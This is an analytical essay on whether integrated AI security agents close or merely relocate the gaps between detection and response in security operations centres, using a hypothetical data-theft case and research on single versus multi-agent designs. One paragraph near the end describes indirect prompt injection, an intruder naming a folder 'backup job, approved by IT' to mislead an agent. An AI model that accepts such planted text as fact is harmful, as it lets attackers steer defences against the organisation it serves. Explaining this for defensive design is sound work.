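# Whether integrated AI cyber defenders remove the gaps between detection and response or move them

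## How cyber defence is divided into stages, and what is lost between them

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team and systems that watch an organisation's networks and respond to attacks on them. MITRE, an American non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, describes several forms of SOC in its handbook *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022). A small college may add the work to somebody's other duties, a large business may have one SOC that coordinates several others, and organisations of any size can hire an outside firm to do it.

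Cyber defence starts with telemetry, the records that computers, networks and services produce about their own activity, such as sign-ins, opened files and connections to websites. Most organisations generate more telemetry than a SOC can process, according to MITRE, and nearly all of it describes people doing their jobs. Defenders therefore reduce it in stages, which NIST, the US standards agency, describes in *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025). Monitoring tools collect records, and software filters them down to a quantity that people can read. Correlation tools gather related records from different sources. Staff receive alerts, which are notices that some activity may be an attack, and declare an incident if the activity meets criteria set in advance. Responders then investigate the incident and contain it, which means limiting the attack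 by, for example, isolating a machine or disabling an account.

The staff divide along similar lines. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (Habibzadeh, Fevzi and Ebrahimi Atani, 2025) describes the usual three tiers. Tier 1 analysts, often juniors, sort incoming alerts and escalate the serious ones to Tier 2 for a full investigation, while Tier 3 handles major incidents and hunts for intruders. Each phase also has its own products. Intrusion detection systems raise alerts, a security information and event management platform collects and correlates logs, and other tools run prepared responses.

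Dividing the work this way makes economic sense because cheap filters and junior staff handle most of it, leaving only the remainder for scarce experts. But the number of parties has grown, and each one adds another handoff. NIST says that when it wrote the previous edition of its guidance, incidents were relatively rare and usually over within a day or two, so a separate team could deal with them. Recovery now often takes weeks or months and may involve lawyers, system owners, cloud providers and contractors.

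### One intrusion, stage by stage

In a hypothetical case, a bookkeeper at an engineering firm types her password into a fake sign-in page. The page is on the attacker's own server, so the firm's telemetry contains no record of the theft.

At 02:10 on a Tuesday the attacker uses the password to sign in to the firm's remote desktop service from a country where the firm has no staff. Between 02:20 and 02:55 he copies 40 gigabytes of design files from the shared drive to the remote desktop. At 03:00 he starts sending them to a commercial file-sharing site at 4 gigabytes an hour, which would take until 13:00.

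| Stage | What it receives | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Detector | All sign-in, file and network records | An alert at 02:11 for an unusual sign-in and another at 02:40 for a bulk download, both of medium severity; nothing about the outbound transfer, because that rule fires only above 5 gigabytes an hour |
| Correlator (joins related alerts) | The two alerts | Two unconnected entries in the analysts' queue |
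| Investigator | One entry at a time, plus access to the logs | At 09:00, a finding that the account is in an intruder's hands and files are leaving, with a request to disable it |
| Responder | The finding and the request | At 10:30, a disabled account and a closed session |

By 10:30 the attacker has 30 of the 40 gigabytes. Nobody at the firm has been especially careless, and every stage has worked roughly as designed.

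### Four things a handoff can lose

Most of the damage happened at handoff gaps, where the firm lost information, time, responsibility and authority to act. A handoff gap, or seam, is a point between two stages of defence where the defenders lose any of these.

Information was lost first. The sign-in service logs the bookkeeper under her user name, and the file server logs her under her employee number. Both original records also contain the remote desktop session number, which would have linked them, but the firm's alert format has no field for it. The correlator matches alerts by account name, so it found no match. The slow transfer fell below the threshold and produced no alert. It remained in the network logs as a potential lead, an unverified clue that an investigation can follow, but nobody had a reason to look there.

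The only analyst on the night shift did not open the download alert until 05:00, and left the sign-in alert for the morning because it looked like an employee travelling. By 05:00 the transfer had been running for two hours and had already sent out 8 gigabytes.

At 05:30, after half an hour of checking, the analyst sent the download alert to the team that runs the shared drive, asking whether it was a backup job. The night shift ended at 06:00. The storage team thought the message was only for their information and assumed that the SOC was handling the case, while the day shift read in the notes that the storage team was. No one worked on it for three hours, and another 12 gigabytes were downloaded. MITRE lists passing information from one shift to the next among the basic kinds of SOC communication. NIST advises teams to track each incident with its assigned actions, their status and their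 expected time frame, but a tracker would have helped here only if someone had already declared an incident.

A day-shift investigator opened the sign-in alert at 08:30, looked up the employee number, and found the download and then the transfer. By 09:00 she knew what was going on, but she could not stop it. The firm's rules let the SOC isolate laptops, but disabling a finance account in payroll week requires the finance director's consent. He was in a meeting until 10:30 and did not know about the transfer, and 6 gigabytes left the firm while she waited. MITRE recommends a written charter, signed by executives, that sets out what a SOC may do. Such a charter may not grant every power, and NIST expects that leadership may keep the decision on high-impact actions such as shutting down critical services. The firm requires the finance director's consent because a mistaken lockout could leave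 the staff unpaid.

Only the remaining 4 gigabytes were transferred while someone was investigating. The losses also made one another worse. If both alerts had included the session number, the correlator could have combined them into one high-severity alert at 02:40, and the night analyst might have opened it before the transfer began. The finance director, however, would still have been asleep. Better information shortens the queue and makes it clearer who is responsible for an alert, but people still need permission to act.

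The same losses occur in real intrusions, which are messier. In 2021 criminals broke into the systems of Ireland's national health service, the Health Service Executive (HSE), through a phishing email that someone opened on 18 March. They moved around the systems for eight weeks before releasing ransomware, which locks an organisation's files until it pays. The review that followed, quoted in The Independent's *HSE ‘missed opportunities’ to detect malicious activity before ransomware attack*, found that several detections of the intruders had led to no investigation. The timeline in the Comptroller and Auditor General's *Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022) shows that Beaumont Hospital alerted the HSE to malicious activity on 12 May, and that the attacker was still browsing folders and opening files that day and the next. The attacker released the ransomware on 14 May. In its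 summary of lessons from the case, HHS, the US health department, pointed to a cause in the HSE's management, which was that no single person at senior executive or management level was responsible for cybersecurity.

Tests by "red teams", who play the attacker with the target's agreement, come closer to allowing a comparison. CISA, the US government's cyber defence agency, runs them for other organisations; CISA (2024) describes one kind as a long simulation of a hostile state's operation, run without notice to the defenders. In August 2026 the agency published the results of two simultaneous tests, one at a government agency and one at a water utility, and Cybersecurity Dive reports that operational silos were among the three main factors that let the attackers in. One of the two SOCs isolated the initial intrusion within minutes. eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps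 in Critical Infrastructure* (2026) reports that the other received alerts but largely allowed the attack to continue, while Bennet (2026), in *CISA Rolls Out Red Team Advisory to Sharpen Cyber Defense Practices*, writes that it never flagged the intruders at all. Both accounts can be true if the detectors raised alerts and nobody acted on them, which would be a clear example of a handoff gap.

The contrast supports only limited conclusions, because two organisations are a tiny sample and they differed in their technology as well as their procedures. The red team also gained full control of both networks, as Paganini (2026) stresses in *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs*, although at the better-defended one it had to restart the exercise on the assumption that an attacker was already inside. Good handoffs made the attack harder and noisier but did not stop it.

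### How a language-model agent works

A large language model takes in text and generates more text. On its own it is of limited use in a security operations centre (SOC) because it cannot search a log or remember earlier cases. *The Evolution of Agentic AI in Cybersecurity* (Vinay, 2025) traces how developers addressed this by building agents, which connect the model to tools and run it in a loop. The model writes out some reasoning and picks an action, ordinary software carries out the action and returns the result as text, and the model revises its plan and repeats the process.

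Each of those actions is a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and gives it inputs. At the engineering firm, an agent might request every record since 02:00 with a given session number from the log store, and get back the sign-in, the file copies and the connection to the file-sharing site. Some tools only read data while others change things, but for the model, a call to disable an account is much like a call to search a log. In practice, the two differ in the permissions that the organisation has attached to each tool.

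The agent's working memory is its context window, the most text the model can take in at once. The window has to hold the agent's instructions, the alert, and the queries and results it is still using. An organisation's logs are generally too large to fit, so the system uses retrieval, selecting a few records from a large store to place in the window. The model can't use the records left out in its reasoning.

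In a long investigation, the record of earlier work eventually fills the agent's context window. The system usually handles this through compaction, which replaces earlier parts of the context with a shorter summary. Three hundred lines of file records might become one sentence saying that the bookkeeper's account downloaded design files overnight. If that sentence omits the session number, the agent must either fetch the records again or continue without the number.

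### Three ways to build the defence

The engineering firm has a *staged pipeline*, a chain of bounded tools, each of which passes a limited output to the next. It would still have a staged pipeline if it replaced its correlator and Tier 1 analyst with language models, as long as each stage received only the previous stage's verdict.

An *integrated agent* is one AI agent that investigates and responds from a single working context, with tools for every stage. Given the sign-in alert at 02:11, it could query the file server and the network logs, follow the session number from one to the other, and disable the account if the firm had authorised it to. It can investigate what it detects without first passing it through an alert format. But Vinay points out that when one model both plans and executes, no other component catches a bad plan or a misread result, and the whole system becomes a single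 point of failure.

In a *shared-record team*, several specialised agents read and write one store of evidence. Vinay describes a typical division of labour, in which a triage agent judges severity and plans the inquiry, an investigator searches the logs and links the evidence, and a verifier tests whether the conclusions follow from it. Each agent has its own context window, but the verifier can use the store to open the original sign-in record instead of relying on the investigator's description of it. A group of agents that only send each other summaries lacks this access and is a staged pipeline, even if its makers call it something else.

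Vendors now sell the "agentic SOC", a term that covers both integrated agents and shared-record teams. Elastic, which sells log-search and security software, defines it in *Streamlining the Security Analyst Experience* by the work that agents do, such as triage, investigation and response, however the customer implements them. Elastic's *Why 2026 is the Year to Upgrade to an Agentic AI SOC* adds that such systems often coordinate several agents. Microsoft's *The agentic SOC* describes both a single agent that follows a stolen credential across identity, device, email and cloud records, and specialised agents that each handle one task, such as isolating devices. Microsoft also puts a layer of fixed rules underneath, which locks the account and isolates the device within seconds, while the agent is beginning to investigate. Automatic containment therefore does not require a language model when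 the pattern is well known. The open question concerns cases like the bookkeeper's, where each record looks innocent alone and someone has to put them together before anyone can justify acting.

How much authority to give an AI system in those cases depends on whether it removes the gaps or moves them. An agent can stop the theft at 02:40 only if its owners have already allowed it to disable accounts and cut connections without asking. On some networks, a wrong guess can delay a payroll or disrupt a hospital ward. Microsoft argues that a defence that must wait for a person to start it will always be at a disadvantage. If only an autonomous agent can close the gaps, defenders have a serious reason to delegate more authority to AI, and that reason grows as attackers get faster. The reason is much weaker if the gaps merely move, for example if the session number is now lost during compaction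 instead of in the alert format. The firm will then have given up the finance director's veto and gained less than it expected.

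## The case that one agent removes the gaps

With access to all the logs and permission to disable accounts, an integrated agent at the engineering firm could have connected the sign-in with the bulk copying and locked the bookkeeper's account before the transfer began at 03:00. No files would have left the firm, and nobody would have had to hand the case to someone else.

Supporters of a single agent argue that most losses happen in handoffs between stages, so a defence with fewer handoffs will lose less. Lack of permission to act is an exception, because the firm could grant that permission to a staged pipeline too.

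### What the sellers claim

Much of the public case for integration comes from companies that sell it. D3 Security's *Unified Intelligence That Reasons Like Your Best Analyst* makes the strongest claims. It describes the company's product, Morpheus, as a single AI system that follows one line of reasoning from the first alert to the response, with "No agent handoffs that lose context". D3 says that when one agent passes results to another, the second sees only the structured output, not the reasoning behind it. It adds that handoffs cause delay, later agents repeat the errors of earlier ones, and auditors have no single chain of reasoning to check. But Morpheus still refers uncertain cases and high-stakes decisions to human analysts, so it keeps the kind of handoff that left the engineering firm waiting for its finance director.

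CrowdStrike (2026), in a September product announcement, similarly says that isolated agents that pass work along in sequence have only partial information, reach wrong or late verdicts, and still leave analysts to do the work. By the company's own count, intruders take 29 minutes on average to move from the first machine they control to another, and the fastest took 27 seconds. The remedy it proposes is closer to a shared-record team than to a single agent. In its new product, a coordinating agent calls in specialists, which investigate in parallel, build on one another's findings in a shared context and arrive at one verdict.

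Elastic's *What is an agentic security operations platform?* focuses on the step from investigation to response. Many SOCs run their prepared responses from a separate automation tool, and Elastic argues that the connection to this tool fails during incidents, when speed matters most. It recommends one platform for detection, investigation and response. A person still approves each action before the platform carries it out, so the response at the engineering firm could also have waited until 10:30 with this design.

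ExtraHop's *What is an Agentic SOC?* (2026) reverses D3's definition. ExtraHop, which sells network monitoring, classes a single general-purpose model on top of existing tools as "Just AI". It describes a truly agentic SOC as the arrangement that D3 warns its customers against, in which a detection agent hands an anomaly to an investigation agent, which then coordinates with a response agent.

None of the four texts reports a trial comparing one design with another. D3 publishes a table in which Morpheus handles alerts faster than four competitors' products, but does not explain how it measured them. The sellers' claims are therefore weak evidence about which design loses less. The better arguments for integration come from probability and information theory.

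### Three weak signals

Attacks are rare, so even a suspicious event usually has an innocent explanation. If a network has one attacker's session for every 10,000 ordinary ones, the odds that a given session is an attack are 1 to 10,000 before anyone looks at the evidence.

In a hypothetical example, three detectors each look for one sign: a sign-in from a new country, a bulk download, or a slow upload to a file-sharing site. Each sign appears in 60% of attacks and 2% of ordinary sessions, so it is 30 times as common in attacks (a likelihood ratio of 30). The signs are also independent within each group, so among attacks, or among ordinary sessions, the presence of one sign doesn't change the probability of the others.

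Bayes' rule tells us to multiply the odds by the likelihood ratio of each sign we observe. One sign raises the odds to 30 to 10,000, a probability of about 0.3%. Three signs raise them to 27,000 to 10,000, or about 73%. Counting sessions gives the same result:

| Signs the defender knows about | Ordinary sessions with them, out of 10 million | Attacks with them, out of 1,000 | Chance that such a session is an attack |
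|---|---|---|---|
| One | 200,000 | 600 | 0.3% |
| Two | 4,000 | 360 | 8% |
| Three | 80 | 216 | 73% |

If a detector that checks for only one sign raised an alert every time it found that sign, analysts would receive 200,000 false alarms along with 600 real ones. So the firm sets a threshold of, say, 5%, and each detector reports "below threshold". The correlator receives the same three reports for a session with all three signs as for a session with none, so its estimate stays at 1 in 10,000. Each detector's threshold is sensible, but the pipeline still misses an attack that an agent with access to all three signs would rate as more likely than not.

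### Why a summary cannot add information

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a general version of this argument. Y is the correct answer (here, whether the session is an attack), C is the full context available to a single agent, including its earlier reasoning, and M is the set of messages that agents in a team pass to one another. The argument assumes that the team computes these messages from C, so M = g(C), where g could be a summary, a verdict or a partly random process.

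The mutual information I(Y;C) measures how much knowing C reduces one's uncertainty about Y, and I(Y;M) measures the same for M. The data processing inequality, a standard result of information theory, relates them:

I(Y;C) ≥ I(Y;M)

Processing the evidence cannot make it more informative about the answer. In the three-signal example, M is "below threshold" for every session, so I(Y;M) is zero, while I(Y;C) is positive because the signs are more common in attacks.

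Tran and Kiela then show that the best possible use of C cannot have a higher error rate than the best possible use of M. Anyone who has C can apply g to it, obtain the message that the team would have sent, and follow the team's rule for turning messages into answers. They will then be wrong exactly as often as the team. The best possible use of C may have a lower error rate, because it can also draw on any information that g removes.

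Error rates are a poor measure of a security system, however. With one attack per 10,000 sessions, a system that never raises an alarm is right 99.99% of the time. *Multi-agent decision making* (Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using a theorem from the statistician David Blackwell. The paper treats any vote, average or debate among agents as a "garbling" of their combined evidence, a version with some detail removed or blurred. Blackwell's theorem implies that an ideal decision maker does at least as well with the original evidence as with the garbled version, however it weighs each kind of mistake. The argument for keeping the evidence together therefore also applies to a firm that would accept a hundred false alarms to avoid one theft.

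Both results are stated as "at least as well", so they allow for ties. A handoff does not make the decision worse if the message keeps everything relevant to it, and we cannot determine from the theory alone how much real handoffs lose.

### Tests with equal budgets

Comparisons between single agents and teams are often unfair because the team does more computing. Tran and Kiela compared a single agent with five kinds of team, giving the single agent and each team the same budget of thinking tokens, the word fragments a model writes while reasoning before it answers. They tested Qwen3-30B, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on FRAMES and MuSiQue, two sets of questions that require the model to connect several facts. In the sequential team, which most resembles a staged pipeline, a planner divides the question into steps, workers solve them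 in order, and another agent writes the answer.

The table gives the share of correct answers, averaged over the four models and both sets of questions.

| Budget (thinking tokens) | Single agent | Sequential team | Best of the five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 40.3% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 42.0% |
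| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.3% |

With a budget of 100 tokens, the teams score higher than the single agent, but Tran and Kiela discount this result because neither design has room for useful reasoning. From 1,000 tokens up, the single agent beats the sequential team by three to four percentage points. Its lead over the best team almost disappears at the largest budgets, but the teams often use far more of their budget. On FRAMES with a limit of 10,000 tokens, Qwen3 used about 1,300 on average as a single agent and scored 26.3%, while a team of workers with different roles used about 4,900 and scored 27.1%.

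The exceptions include a result from the strongest model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. On MuSiQue with a budget of 5,000 tokens, it answered 47.0% of questions correctly when two agents debated and 41.9% as an ordinary single agent, a difference larger than the statistical uncertainty. A prompt that encouraged the single agent to think for longer raised its score to 45.5%. Token budgets are also less reliable for the Gemini models than for the others, because Google treats the budget as a guide and reports token counts that do not match the visible reasoning.

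Dylan, Brennan and colleagues (2026), in *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent*, ran a different test with a similar result. They optimised the prompts of a single agent and of a team with a planner, an executor and a critic, using the same number of model calls to optimise each. On 134 household tasks in a text-based simulation, the team succeeded in 76.9% and the single agent in 75.4%. Chance could easily explain the difference, and the team needed 1.8 times as many calls per task. The planner and critic hardly influenced what the executor did. The test used only one small model, with 7 billion parameters, and a stronger one might make better use of a critic.

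These experiments support using one agent by default for reasoning problems, since it takes fewer resources. Their conditions differ from those in a SOC, because neither involves a security task and Tran and Kiela exclude tool use. Tran and Kiela's sequential workers also all had the original question. Later stages of a pipeline may never receive the original logs, so the losses there could be considerably larger than four points.

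### When several agents can do better

Tran and Kiela expect teams to catch up if they get more computing, or if the single agent no longer makes good use of its context. To test the second condition, they damaged Qwen3's written reasoning on MuSiQue before it gave its answer. When they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, the single agent led the sequential team by 24.3% to 21.7%. With 70% replaced, the team led by 22.5% to 20.0%. They also tried adding irrelevant sentences, which is closer to what happens when an agent reads logs. With 30 extra sentences, the single agent led by 25.6% to 23.3%, but an agent that searches a night's telemetry may have to read past thousands of irrelevant lines.

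*PACE* (2026) lists other cases in which the theorem may not apply to a team, including tasks that need separate contexts or use outside tools in parallel. Tool use matters a great deal in security. If one agent searches the sign-in records while another searches the network logs, their messages contain evidence that was never in the single agent's context, and the assumption that M = g(C) fails. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) describes a proof by Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi that has the same condition. The proof shows that a central decision maker does at least as well as a network of agents, provided that the agents bring in no new evidence from outside.

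An integrated agent can run the same searches itself, which would answer this objection. Once it has all the results, the inequality applies again. But it may get them later than a team would if it searches the sources one at a time and the team searches them all at once. The inequality doesn't account for time, and against the 27-second intruder in CrowdStrike's figures, complete information could easily arrive too late.

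### Sending better messages instead

The three-signal example has a simpler solution than an integrated agent. Each detector could send its likelihood ratio instead of "below threshold". The correlator would then multiply 30 by 30 by 30, apply the result to the prior odds, and reach the same 73%. The pipeline missed the attack because its messages carried too little information, so the example supports more informative messages as much as it supports a single agent.

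Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, confirmed that language models can do this. They gave each of three agents its own sensor reading of a machine's state and an inspection result that all three could see. Each reading was correct 70% of the time, and the errors were independent. Every agent reported only a probability, and a fixed formula combined the reports, counting the shared inspection only once. For both Qwen models, this gave exactly the right joint probability in all 32 possible combinations of evidence.

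The method depends on the signals being independent, which real signals often aren't. Suppose one ordinary session in 1,000 belongs to an employee who is working abroad and uploads a project for a client, producing all three signs. Out of 10 million ordinary sessions, roughly 10,000 would then have all three signs instead of 80, and the chance that such a session is an attack would fall from 73% to about 2%. A correlator that multiplies the ratios would still output 73%. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the same problem with their own method of multiplying agents' probabilities, which is exact only for independent evidence and gives overconfident results otherwise. An investigator with access to the underlying records could check whether the employee had booked a trip.

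In other cases, a probability gives the recipient no useful information. Chu and Shen give the example of two agents who must decide whether a customer received the right connector. One knows which type the customer ordered and the other knows which type arrived. If two types are equally common, each agent can only report a 50% chance of a match, and combining the reports leaves the chance at 50%. In a fuller version of the task, which included capacities and temperatures as well as connectors, combining the agents' probabilities gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases. When the agents forwarded the specifications instead, a model that read them got all 60 right.

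The bookkeeper's session number works like the connector type. The sign-in service can estimate how suspicious the sign-in is, and the file server can do the same for the download, but neither estimate shows that both events belong to one session, so the alert has to include the session number itself. The firm could fix this case without AI by adding a field for the number. But the next attack might depend on a file name or a device identifier, and whoever designs the alert format has to guess which details will matter.

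I think the best argument for integration is that an agent that can query the logs does not depend on somebody else's guess.

A single agent can read the alert, work out what else it needs to know, and go back for it. Chu and Shen tested how much asking helps, using a task in which one agent has an error code and another has a manual listing what to do for each code. Under a tight limit on message length, the team answered 74 of 100 cases correctly when the manual's holder had to send entries without knowing the code, and all 100 when it learned the code first. Writing the entries more compactly removed this advantage for manuals of up to 64 entries, because the whole manual then fitted into one message. An organisation's logs will not fit into one message, so being able to ask should matter more there.

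Agents in a team with shared records can also follow up on questions, since each can open the original records. The argument is therefore strong against pipelines that pass on only verdicts, but much weaker against teams that share their evidence.

### What the single agent must hold

The theorem compares a team with a single agent that already has C and uses all of it. In a SOC, no agent starts from that position, because it works from retrieved records and compacted summaries. If L stands for the complete logs, the agent computes C from L much as the team computes M from C, and the same inequality applies:

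I(Y;L) ≥ I(Y;C)

A search that leaves out the network logs misses the slow transfer, just as a detector does when its threshold is set too high. Tran and Kiela's proof doesn't rule out this failure in an integrated agent, because it starts from the context the agent has already obtained.

An agent can also fail to use evidence that is already in its context. In another of Chu and Shen's tests, the larger Qwen model received a complete manual of 1,024 entries and still answered only 22 of 25 questions correctly. It answered all 25 when they allowed it to reason for longer, so it had the information it needed but had failed to use it. Anchan and Sen build their model around this kind of loss, which they call an attention tax. Integration reduces the total loss only if retrieval, compaction and inattention inside the agent cause less loss than the handoffs it replaces.

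## The case that the gaps move inside the agent

An integrated agent at the engineering firm would not hand the case to a colleague, but it would still pass information from one step to the next. It would query the logs, keep some of the results in its context window, draw a conclusion from them, and act on that conclusion. Information can be lost at each step. A search can miss evidence, a summary can omit it, and the agent can overlook evidence that is still in its context window. Even an agent that reaches the right conclusion may disable the account without closing the remote desktop session, which would let the transfer continue.

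Critics of integration argue that these are the old handoff gaps, moved inside the agent. Small losses compound from step to step. If each of the four steps keeps 90% of the relevant facts, only about 66% reach the end (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).

The losses may also be harder to find. Engineers can inspect and correct an alert format, but the equivalent inside an agent is a summary that the model writes during each investigation and may word differently each time.

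### Where the losses would reappear

The context window is the most obvious place, because the agent cannot reason about anything that retrieval or compaction has left out of it.

Even with a larger window, the agent would still have to choose which leads to follow. After the sign-in alert at 02:11, it could keep watching the account or conclude, as the night analyst did, that an employee was travelling. If it closed the case at 02:15, five minutes before the copying began, its access to the file server's logs would not help.

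The third place a gap can move to is the agent's access. An agent with no connection to the network logs cannot see the transfer, and one that can see it may not be allowed to stop it. *The Seven Deadly Myths of “Autonomous Systems”* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes two meanings of autonomy: a machine's ability to do a job unaided, and its freedom to act without outside control. Its example is NASA's early Mars rovers, which could do more by themselves than NASA let them do. A large team of engineers directed them closely because the consequences of a mistake would have been so serious. An agent that recognises the theft at 02:40 but must wait for the finance director before stopping it is limited in the same way.

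Finally, the gap can move into the agent's own weaknesses. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants text in data that an AI system reads, and the system treats the text as an instruction or a trusted fact. The intruder could copy the design files into a folder named "backup job, approved by IT", and an agent that reads the file records might accept the name as true. This gap is partly new rather than moved, because folder names have no effect on a rule that fires above 5 gigabytes an hour. An attacker can evade that rule only by staying below its threshold, as this one did.

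### Two versions of the claim

The claim that integration "just moves the gaps" can mean, in its strong form, that a firm loses as much inside the agent as it saves on handoffs. In its weak form, it means that some losses reappear inside the agent, and that nobody can tell which design loses less without measuring the losses.

The strong claim predicts that a staged pipeline, an integrated agent and a shared-record team will do equally badly if a firm gives them the same language model, logs, permissions and attacks. This should hold whether the firm counts missed attacks or stolen gigabytes, and only the point of failure should differ. One careful comparison that found a reliable difference between their totals would refute the claim.

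Tran and Kiela's tests already cast doubt on the strong claim that conservation is a general law, because the single agent beat the sequential team at most budgets. If conservation fails there, its proponents need to explain why it should hold for logs. The data processing inequality doesn't explain this, because two chains can both obey it while losing very different amounts of information.

If the weak claim is right, an agent with no handoffs will still miss attacks that could be detected from its own logs, and it will miss more of them as investigations get longer, permissions get narrower or the data gets more hostile. An agent would be evidence against the claim if its accuracy stayed level under all of these conditions and it used nearly everything relevant in the logs to reach its conclusions.

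Few systems are that good, so the weak claim is probably true, but a buyer learns little from it alone. If a firm replaces a pipeline that loses 30% of the evidence with an agent that loses 10%, the weak claim holds and the firm has still made a good purchase. The critics' case therefore depends on how large the new losses are.

### What earlier automation did to the work

The idea that automation can relocate a problem is much older than language models. Its best-known statement is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which is mainly about process plants but includes examples from aircraft cockpits. Bainbridge argued from earlier studies that designers automate the tasks they know how to specify and leave the rest to the operator, who usually has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

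Monitoring a plant and taking over control of it are both harder than they look. Experiments that Bainbridge cites found that even a highly motivated person can stay attentive to a display for only about half an hour when little happens on it. Taking over requires an up-to-date understanding of the plant, and operators who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to develop it. When an alarm calls an operator to a failing plant, they have to act without that understanding.

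The same problem would arise at the engineering firm if its agent referred the bookkeeper's case to the night analyst. She would know only what the agent told her. If she spent half an hour checking it while the transfer was running, the firm would lose another 2 gigabytes, and if she approved the lockout at once, she would add little to the agent's judgement. Bainbridge concluded that if a person must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to use methods and work at a speed that the person can follow. A firm that accepted this would give up much of the speed it bought the agent for.

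Skills also fade from one generation of staff to the next. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day depended on supervisors who had learned the process by running it themselves, and that their successors would not get that experience. Many security analysts learn what normal traffic looks like by handling Tier 1 alerts, so a SOC that gives all those alerts to an agent may later lack people with the experience to supervise it.

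Many engineers of the time divided work by listing what people do better and what machines do better. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) traces these lists, nicknamed MABA-MABA ("Men Are Better At, Machines Are Better At"), to work that Fitts published in 1951. In *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, Dekker and Woods (2002) rejected the method, arguing that automating a task changes what people do and forces them to adapt their skills and routines, so a designer cannot simply move a task from one column to the other. Bradshaw and colleagues, who include Woods, add that automating a subtask makes people and the machine depend on each other in new ways. *ACME*, a USENIX conference talk, applied a similar argument to computing, where automation turns some operator errors into design errors that are harder to detect and fix.

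People who run online services now say much the same about AI. InfoQ (2026) reports a discussion among practitioners, some of them from vendors, who expect human expertise to matter more in novel failures as AI takes over the routine ones. Great Circle (2026) argues that operational work keeps staff familiar with their systems, and that AI tools can erode this familiarity before an incident starts. Both are informed opinion about operations in general, and neither measures security work.

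The older research supports the weak claim much better than the strong one. Bainbridge concluded that "one is not by automating necessarily removing the difficulties", which allows that automation sometimes does remove them. Two results in her review even count against conservation, because automation changed how well people did overall. They controlled a single process better by hand, but did better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator.

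This research also doesn't fully match the claim about AI agents. The losses Bainbridge described affect the people around the machine, so they give good reason to expect trouble where an agent asks for approval or hands over a case it cannot solve. They don't show that evidence disappears inside the agent. The plants she wrote about also had no intruder trying to mislead the controls.

### The attention tax and the handoff tax

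Anchan and Sen published a mathematical model of the agent's internal losses in October 2026. They treat a task as a chain of steps, each a call to a language model, and assume that the task succeeds only if every step does. A single agent carries everything it has read into the next step, so its context grows and each step becomes more likely to fail than it would be for a fresh agent with a short summary. This extra error is called the attention tax.

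Splitting the task among several agents avoids the tax that comes with a long context, since each agent starts with a nearly empty one. But each new agent knows only what its predecessor wrote in the summary, and the error caused by the missing information is called the handoff tax.

The model measures both in log-loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the chance of success. The losses of successive steps add up, and a log-loss of one hundredth is close to a 1% chance of failure. In a small example, counted in hundredths, a fresh agent's first step has a loss of 1. Each further step in the same context has a loss 1 greater than the step before, so a single agent's total loss is 1 + 2 + 3 and so on. If a new agent takes over after every step instead, each step has a loss of 1 and each handoff adds 3, so the total for a task of L steps is L + 3(L − 1).

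| Steps in the task | Single agent's total loss | Chain's total loss | Single agent's chance of success | Chain's chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 9 | 94% | 91% |
| 6 | 21 | 21 | 81% | 81% |
| 7 | 28 | 25 | 76% | 78% |
| 20 | 210 | 77 | 12% | 46% |

The single agent performs better on short tasks, but the chain does better from the seventh step on, a point Anchan and Sen call the crossover depth. A larger penalty for each handoff would make the crossover come later, and a context that fills faster would make it come earlier.

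The chain may never overtake the single agent. Suppose the single agent's penalty rises to 4 per step and stays there. Each further step then adds 4 to both totals (for the chain, 1 for the step and 3 for the handoff), so the chain stays 3 behind. With one step per agent, splitting the work eventually wins only if the attention tax on a late step exceeds the penalty for a handoff. If context length had no effect on accuracy, as Tran and Kiela's proof assumes, a single agent would never do worse, however long the task.

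Handing over less often changes the result. If each agent takes two steps, every pair of steps uses 1 + 2 units and the handoff uses 3, for a total of 6, while a single agent uses 8 for two late steps. A handoff therefore helps only if the fresh agent saves more attention tax over its whole run than the handoff adds.

In this model, the number of agents matters less than how often the context is reset. Anchan and Sen point out that a single agent also incurs the handoff tax when it compacts its context, because its summary serves the same purpose as a note to a colleague. This is probably the best theoretical support for the view that the gaps move inside the agent. During a long investigation, an integrated agent must either let its context grow and incur one tax, or compact it and incur the other.

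Anchan and Sen tested the model on a bookkeeping task with gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. The task was to keep a running balance, and some transactions cancelled or released an earlier amount, identified only by its ID. A single agent worked through each ledger in one conversation. In the split design, a fresh agent took over after every five transactions, with a note from the previous agent. As the single agent's context grew from under 2,000 tokens to over 36,000, its failure rate per step rose from 2.7% to 71%.

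With 20 transactions, the single agent got the final balance right on 49 of 100 ledgers and the split design on 64. With 50 transactions the figures were 4 and 18, and with 100 they were 0 and 10. This time the design with handoffs did better, and the totals differ too much to fit the strong claim.

The experiment is weaker evidence of how much a handoff hurts performance. The estimated effect was 3.6 in the units of the table above, but its margin of error included zero. The model put the crossover at 10 transactions, with an uncertainty range of 6 to 27. The shortest ledgers in the comparison had 20, and nobody observed the single agent doing better. The handoff notes were also unusually good, because the researchers knew that later transactions would refer back at most twelve steps and told each agent to list the last twelve. In an investigation, whoever writes the note doesn't know which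 detail will matter, so handoffs between security agents could hurt performance much more.

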